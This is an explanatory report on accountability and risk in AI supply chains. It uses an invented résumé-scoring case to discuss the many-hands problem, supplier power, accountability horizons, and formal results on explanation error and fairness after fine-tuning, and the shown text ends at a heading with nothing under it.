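# Accountability and risk in AI supply chains

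## How AI products are built by many organisations

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations and components, such as data, models and computing services, that together produce and run an AI product. Few companies now build such a product alone. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the names of about 9,700 organisations with some tie to the development or use of AI from more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. When a product harms someone, several organisations may have contributed, and it is often unclear which of them is accountable.

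### An invented case

Here is an invented case, simpler than most real ones. A lab trains a large language model. A small software vendor wants to sell a tool that sorts job applications, so it buys a few hundred thousand old résumés from a data company, each marked with whether the person got an interview. The vendor uses them to train the lab's model further, so that it can score new applications from 0 to 100. An employer subscribes to the tool and decides that nobody will read applications that score below 70. An applicant with ten years' experience in the same kind of job and a two-year gap between posts scores 58 and gets a rejection by email that night.

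Several organisations may have contributed to the score of 58 and to its falling below the cut-off. The lab's model may have learned from its training text to associate career gaps with poor work. The old résumés may have come from firms that seldom interviewed people with gaps. The vendor may have tested the tool on too few such people, and the employer may have chosen 70 because it was a round number. All of this could be true at once, and each contribution could be small enough to look harmless. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) makes the same point about real hiring tools: a program that extracts information from résumés may show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off.

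| Party | What it controls | What it can see | Whom it has a contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The original model: its training data, its design, the terms of access | Its own training process and the requests that arrive from the vendor; not the cut-off or the employer's decisions | The vendor |
| Data company | Which résumés it collects and how it labels them | Its own records; not the tool that comes out of them | The vendor |
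| Vendor | The further training, the scoring, the tests before sale | The scores and its own test results; not the lab's training data, and little of what the employer does with a score | The lab, the data company, the employer |
| Employer | Which tool to buy, where to set the cut-off, whether a person reads low-scoring applications | The applications and the scores; not the model or the résumés behind them | The vendor |
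| Applicant | The application, and whether to complain | The rejection | Nobody in the chain |

The lab and the employer have no dealings with each other, and the employer may not know whose model it relies on. The applicant bears the loss and has the least information. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a similar pattern in real hiring, where employers often get a high-level summary of a tool instead of its documentation, and vendors have limited knowledge of how their tools perform across workplaces. They relied on published research and legal texts rather than inspecting particular tools, so they describe the usual arrangement. A very large employer can presumably bargain for more information.

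### The parts of the chain

The lab's product is a base model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt or build on. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The vendor used the résumés to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning adjusts those numbers further, using a smaller set of data for a particular task. It costs far less than training from scratch because the model already handles language and only has to learn the task.

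The vendor can use the model through an API without having a copy of it. An API is an interface that lets a customer's software send inputs to a model on its owner's computers and get outputs back. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, report that companies at the time charged for this access by the call, usually on a standard contract, and made few if any checks on who the customer was or what the customer intended. Some developers instead publish models for anyone to download, as Google did with the language model BERT. The supply chain also includes cloud hosting, the rental of computers in somebody else's data centre. The lab may rent its machines from a cloud company and the vendor may run its website on machines from the same one, so a single firm can appear at several points in one chain.

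"Upstream" means closer to the original inputs, and "downstream" means closer to the people whom the product affects. Cen and colleagues count one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. By that test, the lab is upstream of the vendor, and the vendor is upstream of the employer. These labels are relative and can reverse. If the employer sends its hiring decisions back to the vendor for the next round of fine-tuning, it also becomes a data supplier, upstream of the vendor. Cen and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of a network rather than a line. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), makes the related point that a company that deploys a model may also fine-tune it, and so do some of a developer's work.

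Real supply chains have more links than the invented one. Upstream, firms such as Nvidia and TSMC design or make chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and companies such as Scale AI supply and label data. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral offer base models, while others sell testing and monitoring tools. Application builders and their customers are further downstream. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) sorts the participants into six roles: infrastructure, model providers, data providers, intermediaries, consumer-facing firms, and users. Cen and colleagues also include investors, universities, standards bodies and regulators. Any such categories will overlap, since one company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells access to models and runs its own chatbot.

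A hiring tool can combine several models. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) sketches an example in which one program reads scanned documents, a second extracts text from the result, a model uses that text to predict the quality of a candidate, and the hiring tool uses the prediction. Each component could belong to a different company.

### From one organisation to many

In the early days of machine learning, according to Hopkins and colleagues, a single organisation, often a single researcher, would collect the data, choose a model, train it and test it. The data work was the first part to move outside the organisation. To save every group from having to gather, clean and label thousands or millions of examples itself, researchers released shared datasets, such as WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures.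 Paid services followed, including Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a company can hire people online to label data piece by piece.

As models grew, researchers looked for ways to avoid training each one from scratch, and developed transfer learning, a family of methods (including fine-tuning) for adapting an existing model to a new task. Large technology companies also gave away toolkits. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, point out that these differ from older software libraries because they often contain already trained models, so people who use them inherit the original developer's choices of data. Cobbe and colleagues describe a broader shift in software over recent decades, from finished programs on a disk towards products that developers assemble from ready-made services, each of which keeps running on its supplier's machines.

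General-purpose models made it common for companies to build products on other organisations' models. Hopkins and colleagues say this accelerated after 2022, as generative models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini spread. A company with no machine learning staff could now build on a model that already did most of what it needed. The practice is somewhat older, though. Cobbe and colleagues' examples include copywriting software built on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition for universities.

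Firms have good reasons to work this way. Advanced models need quantities of data, computing power and scarce expertise that only a few companies can afford, and a supply chain lets everyone else pay to use the result. The vendor in the invented case could never have trained a language model, but it may know a good deal about recruitment that the lab does not. Cen and colleagues make the general case for specialisation, arguing that an organisation that concentrates on one part of the work can develop practices that suit it. Hopkins and colleagues go further and see the division of labour as a sign that the industry is maturing, and as not inherently harmful. These arguments rest on economic reasoning, not measured savings, but they are hard to dispute, and anyone proposing to bring everything back in-house would have to explain who could still afford to build anything. The drawback is that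 each firm now depends on work that it did not do and often cannot check.

### Many hands

The many hands problem is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many people helped to produce. Political theorists raised it about governments, where many officials handle a policy before it takes effect. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in a 1996 essay. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later restated the essay's argument and extended it to machine learning.

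Nissenbaum's argument rests on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and what they did was faulty. When many hands are involved, the cause is harder to identify. The event just before the harm is easy to find, but the decision that mattered may have been made elsewhere. In the hiring case, the visible cause is that the score fell below the employer's cut-off. Months earlier, another company chose which résumés the system would learn from, and that choice may have mattered more.

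For computing, Nissenbaum found the difficulty at four levels:

- Companies and other institutions produce most software, and inside them no one person makes all the decisions about it.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and some modules come from outside.
- Finished systems depend on other systems, which may be unreliable or fit together badly.
- Hardware contributes as well, so that a fault may lie in the code, in the machine or in the connection between them.

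The essay names three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they are tempted to blame the computer, and the software industry claims ownership of its products while disclaiming liability for them. In each case, nobody accepts responsibility for the resulting harm. Some of those involved are sincerely unsure of their part in it and others are avoiding the question, and outsiders often can't tell which.

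A pre-trained machine learning component is itself the work of many people, so the same problem recurs inside each one. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think that tracing such harms is technically challenging but not impossible in principle, and that people can address the challenge. This matters because there would be little point in arguing over who should find the causes of the applicant's score if nobody could find them.

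### Two meanings of accountability

People use the word "accountability" in two senses, which the political scientist Mark Bovens distinguishes in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010). In one sense, it is a virtue of an organisation or official, such as openness, fairness or a willingness to explain. American writers and politicians favour this sense, which is loose enough to cover almost anything. Bovens cites a survey of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found the word in 50 to 70 titles in every two-year term but seldom in the text of the bills.

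As a mechanism, accountability is a relationship between an actor and what Bovens calls a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information.

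A vendor can be accountable in the virtue sense without being accountable in the mechanism sense. Suppose that it publishes its fairness tests and answers every letter. The applicant may still have no one who can demand the tests that the vendor left out, or do anything about a bad result. Cobbe and colleagues adopt the mechanism sense for this kind of reason. They are also wary of the phrase "accountable AI" because it tends to present a duty of organisations as a technical feature of software.

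Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from Bovens's definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the hiring case, "who" is obviously hard to answer, but so is "to whom". If the tool marks down everyone with a career gap, it is unclear whether the vendor owes an explanation only to this applicant or to everyone it marked down.

### When the hands belong to separate firms

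*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) lists four ways a forum can get around the many hands problem inside one organisation. The forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, or call the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. It can also treat every member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair, or judge each individual by what they did.

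Most of the ways to hold a single organisation accountable fail along a supply chain. The lab, the data company, the vendor and the employer are separate organisations with no common chief executive, and a court cannot summon them as one body. Anyone seeking to hold "the company" to account must first ask which company, then work out what each one contributed. This is slow and requires information that the firms have no duty to share with one another. *No One to Blame*, a 2026 framework of the ways in which accountability for AI fails, treats the difference as important enough to have separate entries for responsibility that spreads within an organisation and responsibility that spreads between several.

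Nissenbaum already counted modules from outside suppliers among the many hands, so the difference between AI supply chains and earlier software is partly one of degree. But a company that bought a software component in 1996 typically received a finished thing and put it into its own product, while a company that uses a model through an API depends on a system that its supplier continues to run and control. Unlike a team of engineers, the participants may also be unaware of one another and, as Cobbe and colleagues note, need never have decided to work together.

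In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on the mapping project, Cen reports that confidentiality clauses in contracts between companies hide many of the links that outsiders would want to trace. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that uses an AI system may not know about its risks: a supplier may know of a risk and keep it confidential, a supplier may have created a risk without noticing, or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' work and appear only when the system is in use. More disclosure would help with the first problem, but suppliers cannot disclose risks they have not noticed.

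Sharma and Molamohammadi make the stronger claim that even with full cooperation, no single actor could see enough to audit a whole hiring system. This seems to go too far, because firms that cooperated fully could give their records to one auditor, who could test the assembled tool. The claim is much more plausible as a description of what each firm can see from its own position. Even when responsibility is spread along a chain, not everyone in the chain necessarily shares it. Cobbe and colleagues accept that some suppliers have no meaningful effect on the outcome, and that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account.

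Research on the problem has grown from three bodies of work. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI, from data labellers to developers of finished products. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they asked which ethical issues the interviewees saw as within their ability and responsibility to address. Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who come from law and computer science, ask how accountability can work when the companies that produce AI are not the ones that use it, and what role the power of large suppliers plays. Cen, Hopkins, Madry and their colleagues ask what happens to models when several organisations develop them in sequence, and which organisations depend on which.

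## Two explanations: how engineers divide their work, and how suppliers use their power

Many technology companies give their engineers checklists and guidelines for thinking about harm. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found that their 27 interviewees often saw the questions in such guidelines as beyond their power, their abilities or their job.

David Gray Widder was then at Carnegie Mellon University and Dawn Nafus at Intel Labs. They recruited participants through public email addresses, people they already knew, paid services and referrals from other participants. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open source projects (which publish their code for anyone to use). The companies ranged from start-ups to firms with more than 100,000 workers. The participants worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa,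 and all but one identified as men. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewers prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. Most took about an hour.

### Responsibility is always somewhere else

Participants believed that people gain control over harm as they get closer to a particular use. An academic researcher at the top of the chain, where people make general-purpose methods and tools, described a way of tuning machine learning models that could have endless applications. Asked about worrying uses, he could think only of the general ways people abuse machine learning. One participant compared such work to making a machine that makes pipe. The machine's maker cannot stop the harm if a buyer turns the pipe into gun barrels, the participant said, "because I didn't make the gun".

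An engineer in the middle of the chain, who built translation demos from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the underlying software framework because other people had written it. He also didn't think it was his job to correct biased translations, because he thought the next engineer would know about bias. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

Further down the supply chain, a technical lead worked for a company that sold virtual reality services to defence clients. The company vetted its customers, which people at the top of the chain saw no way to do. But program managers talked to the customers, and the technical lead was glad that this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

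So even the people closest to the end use passed responsibility on. In the hiring case, the lab's engineer would presumably point to the vendor, and the vendor's engineer to a sales colleague or to the employer that chose the cut-off. An earlier interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), also found that developers wanted to prevent harm but ultimately left the main responsibility to their users. Widder and Nafus did not think people were making excuses. The translation engineer, for example, began by apologising that his project was too simple to be useful for ethics research.

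### What cuts the ties, and what restores them

Modularity means building a system from separate parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Programmers have relied on it since the 1970s because nobody could hold all of a large program in their head. But Widder (2023) explains in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that modularity breaks up the knowledge that ethical work needs. Someone who trains a model on data that another group collected can't easily tell whether the data is biased. One student in the interviews was building software to detect cancer and did not know what the X-ray machine that produced the images looked like.

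The division of labour inside companies has a similar effect. One user experience researcher talked to customers regularly, but the engineers who filled in the ethics assessment did not. Some teams gave the paperwork to contractors. The wish to scale further weakens ties with customers. One participant knew all his clients but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000. Others worried that raising ethics with every customer would slow down sales.

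Other experiences bring people back into contact with the effects of their work. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported what a customer was doing with its software. A team building a body scanner tried it on themselves and talked frankly about how it felt. A participant who worked on a general-purpose framework found it hard to answer acquaintances who asked whether AI work meant helping drones to kill people. Another engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would report them for taking breaks. Her team neglected the project until the client gave up. These cases show that people sometimes had more influence than their job descriptions suggested.

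A sample of 27 interviews is normal for the field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, and the 106 that used interviews had 27 participants on average. A sample of this size, drawn partly from the researchers' own contacts, can reveal a way of thinking but can't show how common it is. Nobody checked what the participants said about their work against what they did.

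Widder and Nafus first posted the paper in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so their participants mostly discussed software libraries, vision systems and the like. Deng and colleagues report that awareness has since grown and ethical work has become more routine, although training and support from employers still lag. Engineers who have never been asked to think about harm are probably rarer now. But building on other organisations' models has become more common, which creates more opportunities to pass a problem along.

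### Located accountability and three remedies

Widder and Nafus take their alternative from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at a multinational technology company. In *Located accountabilities in technology production*, Suchman (2002) accepted that in a large enterprise "no one of us is responsible for the outcomes of our collective labor", but she did not treat this as an excuse. Her idea of located accountability is that responsibility starts from one's own partial view and working relations, not from a view of the whole. An engineer who follows it does not have to foresee every use of a model, but does have to find out who else is involved, what they know and how that affects the engineer's own part of the work.

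Suchman gives the example of a law firm where the lawyers described coding documents for a database as mindless work, fit for automation or outsourcing. Her team visited the coders' floor, where the lawyers seldom went, and found people making careful judgements about thousands of documents. The team then designed a prototype that would remove some of the tedium and leave the judgement to the coders. Meanwhile, the firm's technology director told the team that management might send the work to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the coders' supervisor. The team could explain to management why the work was valuable, but had no say in the decision.

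Widder and Nafus propose three remedies, which they did not test. The mildest is to keep modularity and make it clearer who does what. A model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, tests and known flaws, would accompany the model, and each company would add what it knew. In the hiring case, the data company would record which employers its résumés came from, and the vendor would add how the tool scored people with career gaps. Firms could adopt this easily because it doesn't change how they divide their work. But the card would leave out harms that fall outside every company's part of the work, as well as the views of the people affected. Regulators, journalists and academics would have to raise those.

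A more demanding remedy is to strengthen the links between firms. Customers would ask suppliers whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the labellers earned a fair wage, as buyers of physical goods commonly do, and would back this up with contracts. Suppliers could also make misuse harder. One participant's team had removed tools that made it too easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into facial recognition (whose face is it?). A determined customer could still train such a system, so this approach only slows harmful use, and it doesn't guarantee that the people harmed will be heard. Asking suppliers questions also works only if they answer, and a large lab may not reply to a small vendor.

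The most radical remedy is to reject modularity and build each system with the people it is for. The researcher Mary Gray did this with community health workers in North Carolina, meeting weekly for 19 months and then biweekly for another six to create a patient intake form. A system built this way is more likely to suit the place where people use it. But the work is slow, it deters investors who want products that scale, and it leaves the team unsure which outside tools it can still rely on. An employer might design its own hiring process with applicants this way, but it is hard to see how a vendor could do so for thousands of employers.

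### Dependence on large suppliers

Cobbe and colleagues focus on the companies in the same supply chains and ask which ones depend on which others. They base their analysis on four features of the chains.

The organisations that share the work of producing, deploying and using an AI system rely on one another, though not equally. A lab with thousands of customers would lose little if one vendor stopped using its model, but the vendor might have no product without it. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the lab's power to this imbalance. Dependence also spreads faults. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups, so will every application built on it.

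The chain keeps changing. When one service detects a face in a video, it may trigger a second company's service to identify the person and a third company's to raise an alert, so different companies may take part each time the system runs. Suppliers also update their models, and customers add and drop services, so a record of who was involved may be wrong a few months later.

The largest suppliers are integrated, meaning that each operates in many markets and at many stages of production. Such a company may own the data centres, train the models, run the API and sell office software that uses the same models. It can also use customers' data to improve its models, so customers contribute to its research.

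The last feature Cobbe and colleagues describe is consolidation, mainly around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Even a developer that avoids these firms' AI services often rents their computers, or buys from a company that does.

Some of the paper's facts are out of date. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that OpenAI used only Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and sold its commercial services only through it. In 2025 OpenAI said it was using Google's cloud to run ChatGPT and its API, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now serve customers through any cloud company, though Microsoft remained its primary partner. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that OpenAI has since agreed to sell its models through Google Cloud too, making them available from all three major US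 cloud companies.

OpenAI therefore depends less on any one of them, but the same three companies remain at the centre. Fried points out that business customers can now buy OpenAI's models without dealing with OpenAI separately. This is convenient for customers, and it puts another company between OpenAI and whoever uses its model.

### The accountability horizon

The accountability horizon is the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see who is involved or what they do. In the hiring case, the vendor knows the lab and the employer, and may know which cloud company the lab rents from, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the lab's training data. Cobbe and colleagues think most organisations can see about one step along the chain, or perhaps two.

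Suppose somebody has to assess the risk that the tool will reject good applicants. That person needs to know how the lab and the vendor built and tested the system, and how employers will use it. The lab can't anticipate that one of the vendor's customers will choose a cut-off of 70, the employer can't examine how the lab and the vendor built the tool, and the vendor knows only part of how the tool is built and used. Even a good assessment may soon be out of date, because the lab can update the model a month later. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably, which makes managing them "difficult if not impossible".

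A more recent example is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company gives a language model before a user types anything. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each company in a chain can add its own instructions but see only those. If the hiring tool began to mark down one group of applicants, the vendor could not tell whether the cause was its own prompt, one added earlier in the chain or the combination.

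The strong version of this argument faces a good objection. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), drawing on a decade of auditing AI systems, argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that AI as an impenetrable black box is largely a myth. In their experience, evaluators mostly need to know what happened to people and can often do without access to the model's inner workings. The vendor could run the same application through the tool with and without the two-year gap and compare the scores, without the lab's help. This test could reveal the unfairness without revealing who introduced it. The horizon is therefore a much greater obstacle to assigning fault than to detecting a problem.

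Cobbe and colleagues mention some ways to extend the horizon. Suppliers could check who their customers are, as banks do, and monitor how those customers use a service. Suppliers could also track data as it passes between companies. Customer checks and monitoring would let a supplier see only a step or two further along the chain, and a supplier that benefits from not knowing has little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

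### Control without liability

A supplier that keeps its model on its own computers can change, restrict or withdraw it at any time. Cobbe and colleagues report that suppliers use their terms of service to reserve these rights, set rules on how customers may use the product, and disclaim liability for the results of that use. Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms.

Suppose the lab updates its model and the applicant's score falls from 72 to 58. The vendor had no part in the change and may not notice it, but under terms like these it could not expect the lab to pay for the consequences. A court might reject a disclaimer, but only if somebody brings a case. Cobbe and colleagues add that European data protection law and the draft AI Act of the time tended to give customers duties that only suppliers could carry out.

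Suppliers can also reduce their exposure by moving work abroad as a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity where the law makes it cheaper or less risky. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of cleaning and labelling data, which AI companies often contract out to firms that employ low-paid workers in countries with weaker privacy or labour protection. Cheap water, cheap energy and lax planning rules can also influence where companies put their computers. Widder describes how OpenAI said it was not responsible for the pay and conditions of people who filtered traumatic material for ChatGPT, because a subcontractor employed them. He compares this to Nike's early response to criticism of the sweatshops that made its shoes.

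Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider borders from the side where the affected people live. They found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone.

One system that Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm. Its developers had worked with an academic centre on another continent. The system missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data included nobody of that age. The institutions that commissioned the audit received the report in 2020 and never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that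 when a model's documentation is in one country, its training in a second and the children in a third, each party can truthfully say that the obligation belongs to someone else. A government whose country hosts none of the computers and makes up a small part of the supplier's market may have nobody it can effectively hold to account.

Most of this evidence comes from the two auditors' own work, and they have an interest in more auditing. Outsiders cannot check the findings on the child-welfare system while the report stays secret. The case also differs from regulatory arbitrage, since the auditors do not suggest that anyone sent the work abroad to escape the law. Borders did not prevent the audit. The international institution that had funded the system prompted it, and the auditors got broad access to the data. A funder can apparently demand answers across a border, and can also keep them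 private. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accordingly blame the shortage of audits on a lack of funders who require them.

### Where the two explanations part

Cobbe and colleagues' paper is conceptual. They did not measure how often a horizon prevented a proper risk assessment, and they say that they offer no concrete technical or organisational proposals. A legal scholar who reviewed the paper on Jotwell, a site for reviews of new legal research, praises the analysis but points out that courts and legislators have long dealt with harms involving several companies, and that their methods are still useful models.

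Cen and colleagues cite both works as accounts of responsibility spread along a chain, but the two differ on the cause. Widder and Nafus acknowledge the profit motive but mainly blame working culture. They argue that engineers learn to see staying out of what happens beyond their own module as good practice, so their remedy is to build better relations. Cobbe and colleagues blame dependence and law. A supplier can set the terms when its customers cannot do without it, and the law largely allows this. They want legal duties to depend on who actually has control, whatever the contract says.

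Some of Widder and Nafus's own interviews fit the second explanation. The virtual reality company's technical lead did not trust Facebook, yet his company used Facebook's headsets and sold through its platform. He compared this arrangement to building on sand. Nearly half of the participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which suggests that law can change what engineers see as part of their job.

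The disagreement matters in practice when the vendor asks the lab how its model treats career gaps and the lab does not answer. Widder and Nafus would try to make such questions a normal part of doing business. Cobbe and colleagues would expect the lab to keep ignoring them until it had a duty to answer, because the vendor has little to bargain with. Such duties would fall mostly on a few large firms, and the Jotwell reviewer warns that rules aimed at large firms can protect them from smaller rivals.

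## Modelling and measuring AI supply chains

People could change engineers' habits and suppliers' contracts, but Hopkins and colleagues, including Sarah Cen and Aleksander Madry, argue that some of the difficulty is technical and would remain even if everyone in the chain were honest and helpful. They support this with mathematical proofs and experiments.

### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues describe an AI supply chain as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a component, meaning a model or a dataset. An arrow runs from one component to another if the second depends on the first. The hiring tool in the invented case looks like this:

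training text → base model → scoring model ← old résumés

The scoring model has two parents, the base model and the résumés. The lab's training text is a more distant ancestor. The graph covers only models and datasets, so it omits the employer's cut-off of 70, one of the decisions that led to the rejection.

Hopkins and colleagues think AI components are like the ingredients of a blended soup, hard to separate once combined, and call this property non-modularity. They formally define a chain as non-modular if different versions of its components could have produced a final model that behaves in exactly the same way. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a lab's base model on résumés to score job applicants. If the resulting model marks down career gaps, the scores alone would not reveal whether the lab's training text or the résumés caused it to do so.

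This conflicts with the engineers' belief that they can treat each module separately. The engineers are partly right, because the vendor can often replace one lab's model with another's without rebuilding its product. But the vendor can't easily divide a score of 58 into the lab's share and its own. Neumann and Singh (2026) add in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that some parts of a chain do stay separable.

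The formal definition is also very broad. A program that doubles a number and then triples it behaves like one that triples it and then doubles it, so plenty of ordinary software would count as non-modular. The definition concerns what someone can learn from the finished product, but if the lab and the vendor cooperated, they could also test the base model before fine-tuning, or repeat the fine-tuning with different résumés and compare the scores.

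The graph also allows a precise definition of the accountability horizon, as the number of steps beyond which a component's owner cannot see interactions between the component's ancestors. If the data company had copied some résumés from websites that were also in the lab's training text, the scoring model would have learned from the same people twice and might be overconfident about applicants like them, but the vendor would have no reason to check for this.

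Control is "dispersed" when a change upstream has effects that no change downstream can reverse. If a lab updates its model, a vendor that uses it can fine-tune the new version but may be unable to get the old behaviour back. Two teams in one company could resolve this together, whereas the vendor may have to find another supplier.

Arrows can also form a cycle. Applicants might use the lab's model to write résumés, some of which end up online and in the training text for the model's next version. Hopkins and colleagues warn that such loops can make text more and more alike, though other data entering the loop may dampen the effect.

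### How explanations lose accuracy

Suppose the vendor has to explain a score, but its tool relies on other companies' models. A common method is to make many small changes to the application, record how the output changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. Hopkins and colleagues call this formula a local linear explanation. For a model g and an input z, it is the set of weights W that best predicts g(z + δu) − g(z) from random changes u, where δ sets the size of the changes. The popular program LIME works this way.

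Hopkins and colleagues assume that the vendor can explain only its own model and must get explanations of the other models from its suppliers. The vendor then multiplies the explanations together, following the chain rule of calculus. For example, a supplier's model might rate the continuity of a career, subtracting 0.1 points for each month's gap, and the vendor's model might add 5 points to its score for each point of continuity. Each month's gap then lowers the vendor's score by half a point. If both figures are 10% too high, the combined figure is 21% too high.

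Their first theorem limits how large the error can become in a chain of d models, each feeding the next:

E ≤ C₃ᵈ⁻¹ × U + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃ᵈ⁻²)

Here E is the expected squared error in the final explanation, and U is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream. C₃ is the factor by which each step can multiply the error it receives, and C₄ is the new error that each step can add. With illustrative values of C₃ = 2, C₄ = 0.01 and U = 0.01, E is at most 8 × 0.01 + 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 0.15 for a chain of four models, which is fifteen times the original error, and at most 2.55 for a chain of eight.

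The limit grows exponentially only if C₃ is greater than 1. With C₃ = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, it would never exceed 0.02, however long the chain. In the proof by Hopkins and colleagues, C₃ depends on how strongly each model can magnify a change in its input and how noisy the explanations are. More accurate explanations from every supplier would therefore help, but might not be enough if the models magnify small changes. The proof also shows that some chain reaches the limit. That chain has the maximum magnification at every step, and a typical chain may do much better.

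The theorem also assumes that each company's errors are random, average to zero and are independent of the errors upstream. A supplier that wanted to make its model look fair would produce errors that are all in the same direction, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Hopkins and colleagues simulated chains of small neural networks trained on artificial data with 12 features. They ran 50 trials and compared explanations for 100 inputs in each. The longer the chain, or the more suppliers each model had, the more the combined explanation differed in direction from one computed with access to the whole system.

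They also measured "recourse error", which matters most to the rejected applicant because people use explanations to decide what to change before they apply again. Recourse error is the extra distance someone would have to go to reverse the decision by following the combined explanation instead of the one computed from the whole system. It was consistently positive and grew with the length of the chain. The applicant might spend months on a course that barely raises the score, when a clearer account of the two-year gap would have been enough.

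The networks in the simulation were not meant to predict anything useful, so the results are about the method of combining explanations and don't measure how wrong a real hiring tool's explanations are. The team used 50 or 100 altered inputs per explanation. It describes hundreds or thousands as typical, so the explanations were probably noisier than usual.

The main weakness is the assumption that the vendor cannot explain the whole system directly. If it can send altered applications through all the models and read the final scores, it doesn't need its suppliers' explanations. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that making so many calls could raise the cost by several orders of magnitude. That is a good reason not to do it for every applicant, but a much weaker one when a single applicant has complained or an auditor wants to check a sample.

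### Fairness set upstream

A lab may try to make its model fair before anyone builds on it. In the second case study, Hopkins and colleagues study how fine-tuning affects this fairness. They define the lab's goal as a kind of independence, meaning that once certain other facts are known, the model's output should give no further information about a sensitive attribute such as sex. Several common definitions of fairness fit this form.

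Their second theorem treats the base model as a fixed set of features, each with a weight. Fine-tuning keeps the features and learns new weights, r. The size of the new weights then has a lower and an upper limit:

(εᵥ / εₚ) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ ηᵥ × C₆

Suppose the lab made its model's output nearly independent of sex, allowing only a small dependence εₚ, and the vendor wants scores nearly independent of age, allowing a dependence of at most ηᵥ. Let εᵥ be the dependence on sex after fine-tuning. If the old résumés bring back a preference for men, εᵥ rises and the vendor needs larger weights, but ηᵥ limits how large they can be. The vendor may have to accept less fairness on age or less accurate scores.

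In the proof, C₅ and C₆ depend on the direction of the new weights as well as on the features, so they are not true constants. A vendor might therefore find weights that leave a wide gap between the limits. The theorem shows how a conflict can arise, but only an experiment can show whether there is one in practice.

Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to identify the type of bird in images from Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The background served as the sensitive attribute because it often correlates with the type of bird but should not affect the answer. The team trained base models with fairness penalties of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned each one with further penalties.

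Fine-tuning could undo the fairness of the base model, as earlier research had also found. Constraints on the base model still affected the models built on it, although some people had concluded from such findings that they would not. The stronger the constraint, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness downstream. The kind of fairness chosen upstream affected this trade-off more than the kind chosen downstream, and choosing the same kind at both stages brought no consistent benefit.

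Hopkins and colleagues used ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, for all the models and fine-tuned only its last layer. This matches the theorem, which assumes fixed features, but a vendor that can adjust a whole language model has more freedom and may face a milder trade-off. The strongest penalties may also have left the base models with poorer features, which would harm any later use. The team does not conclude that labs should ignore fairness, since leaving a model unconstrained is also a choice that has downstream effects.

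If the same thing happens in hiring tools, the lab could truthfully report that its model passed a fairness test, even as the vendor truthfully reports that the lab's choices made the vendor's own target harder to reach. The lab's test result would be weak evidence of how the finished tool treats applicants.

### Harms that tests of separate parts miss

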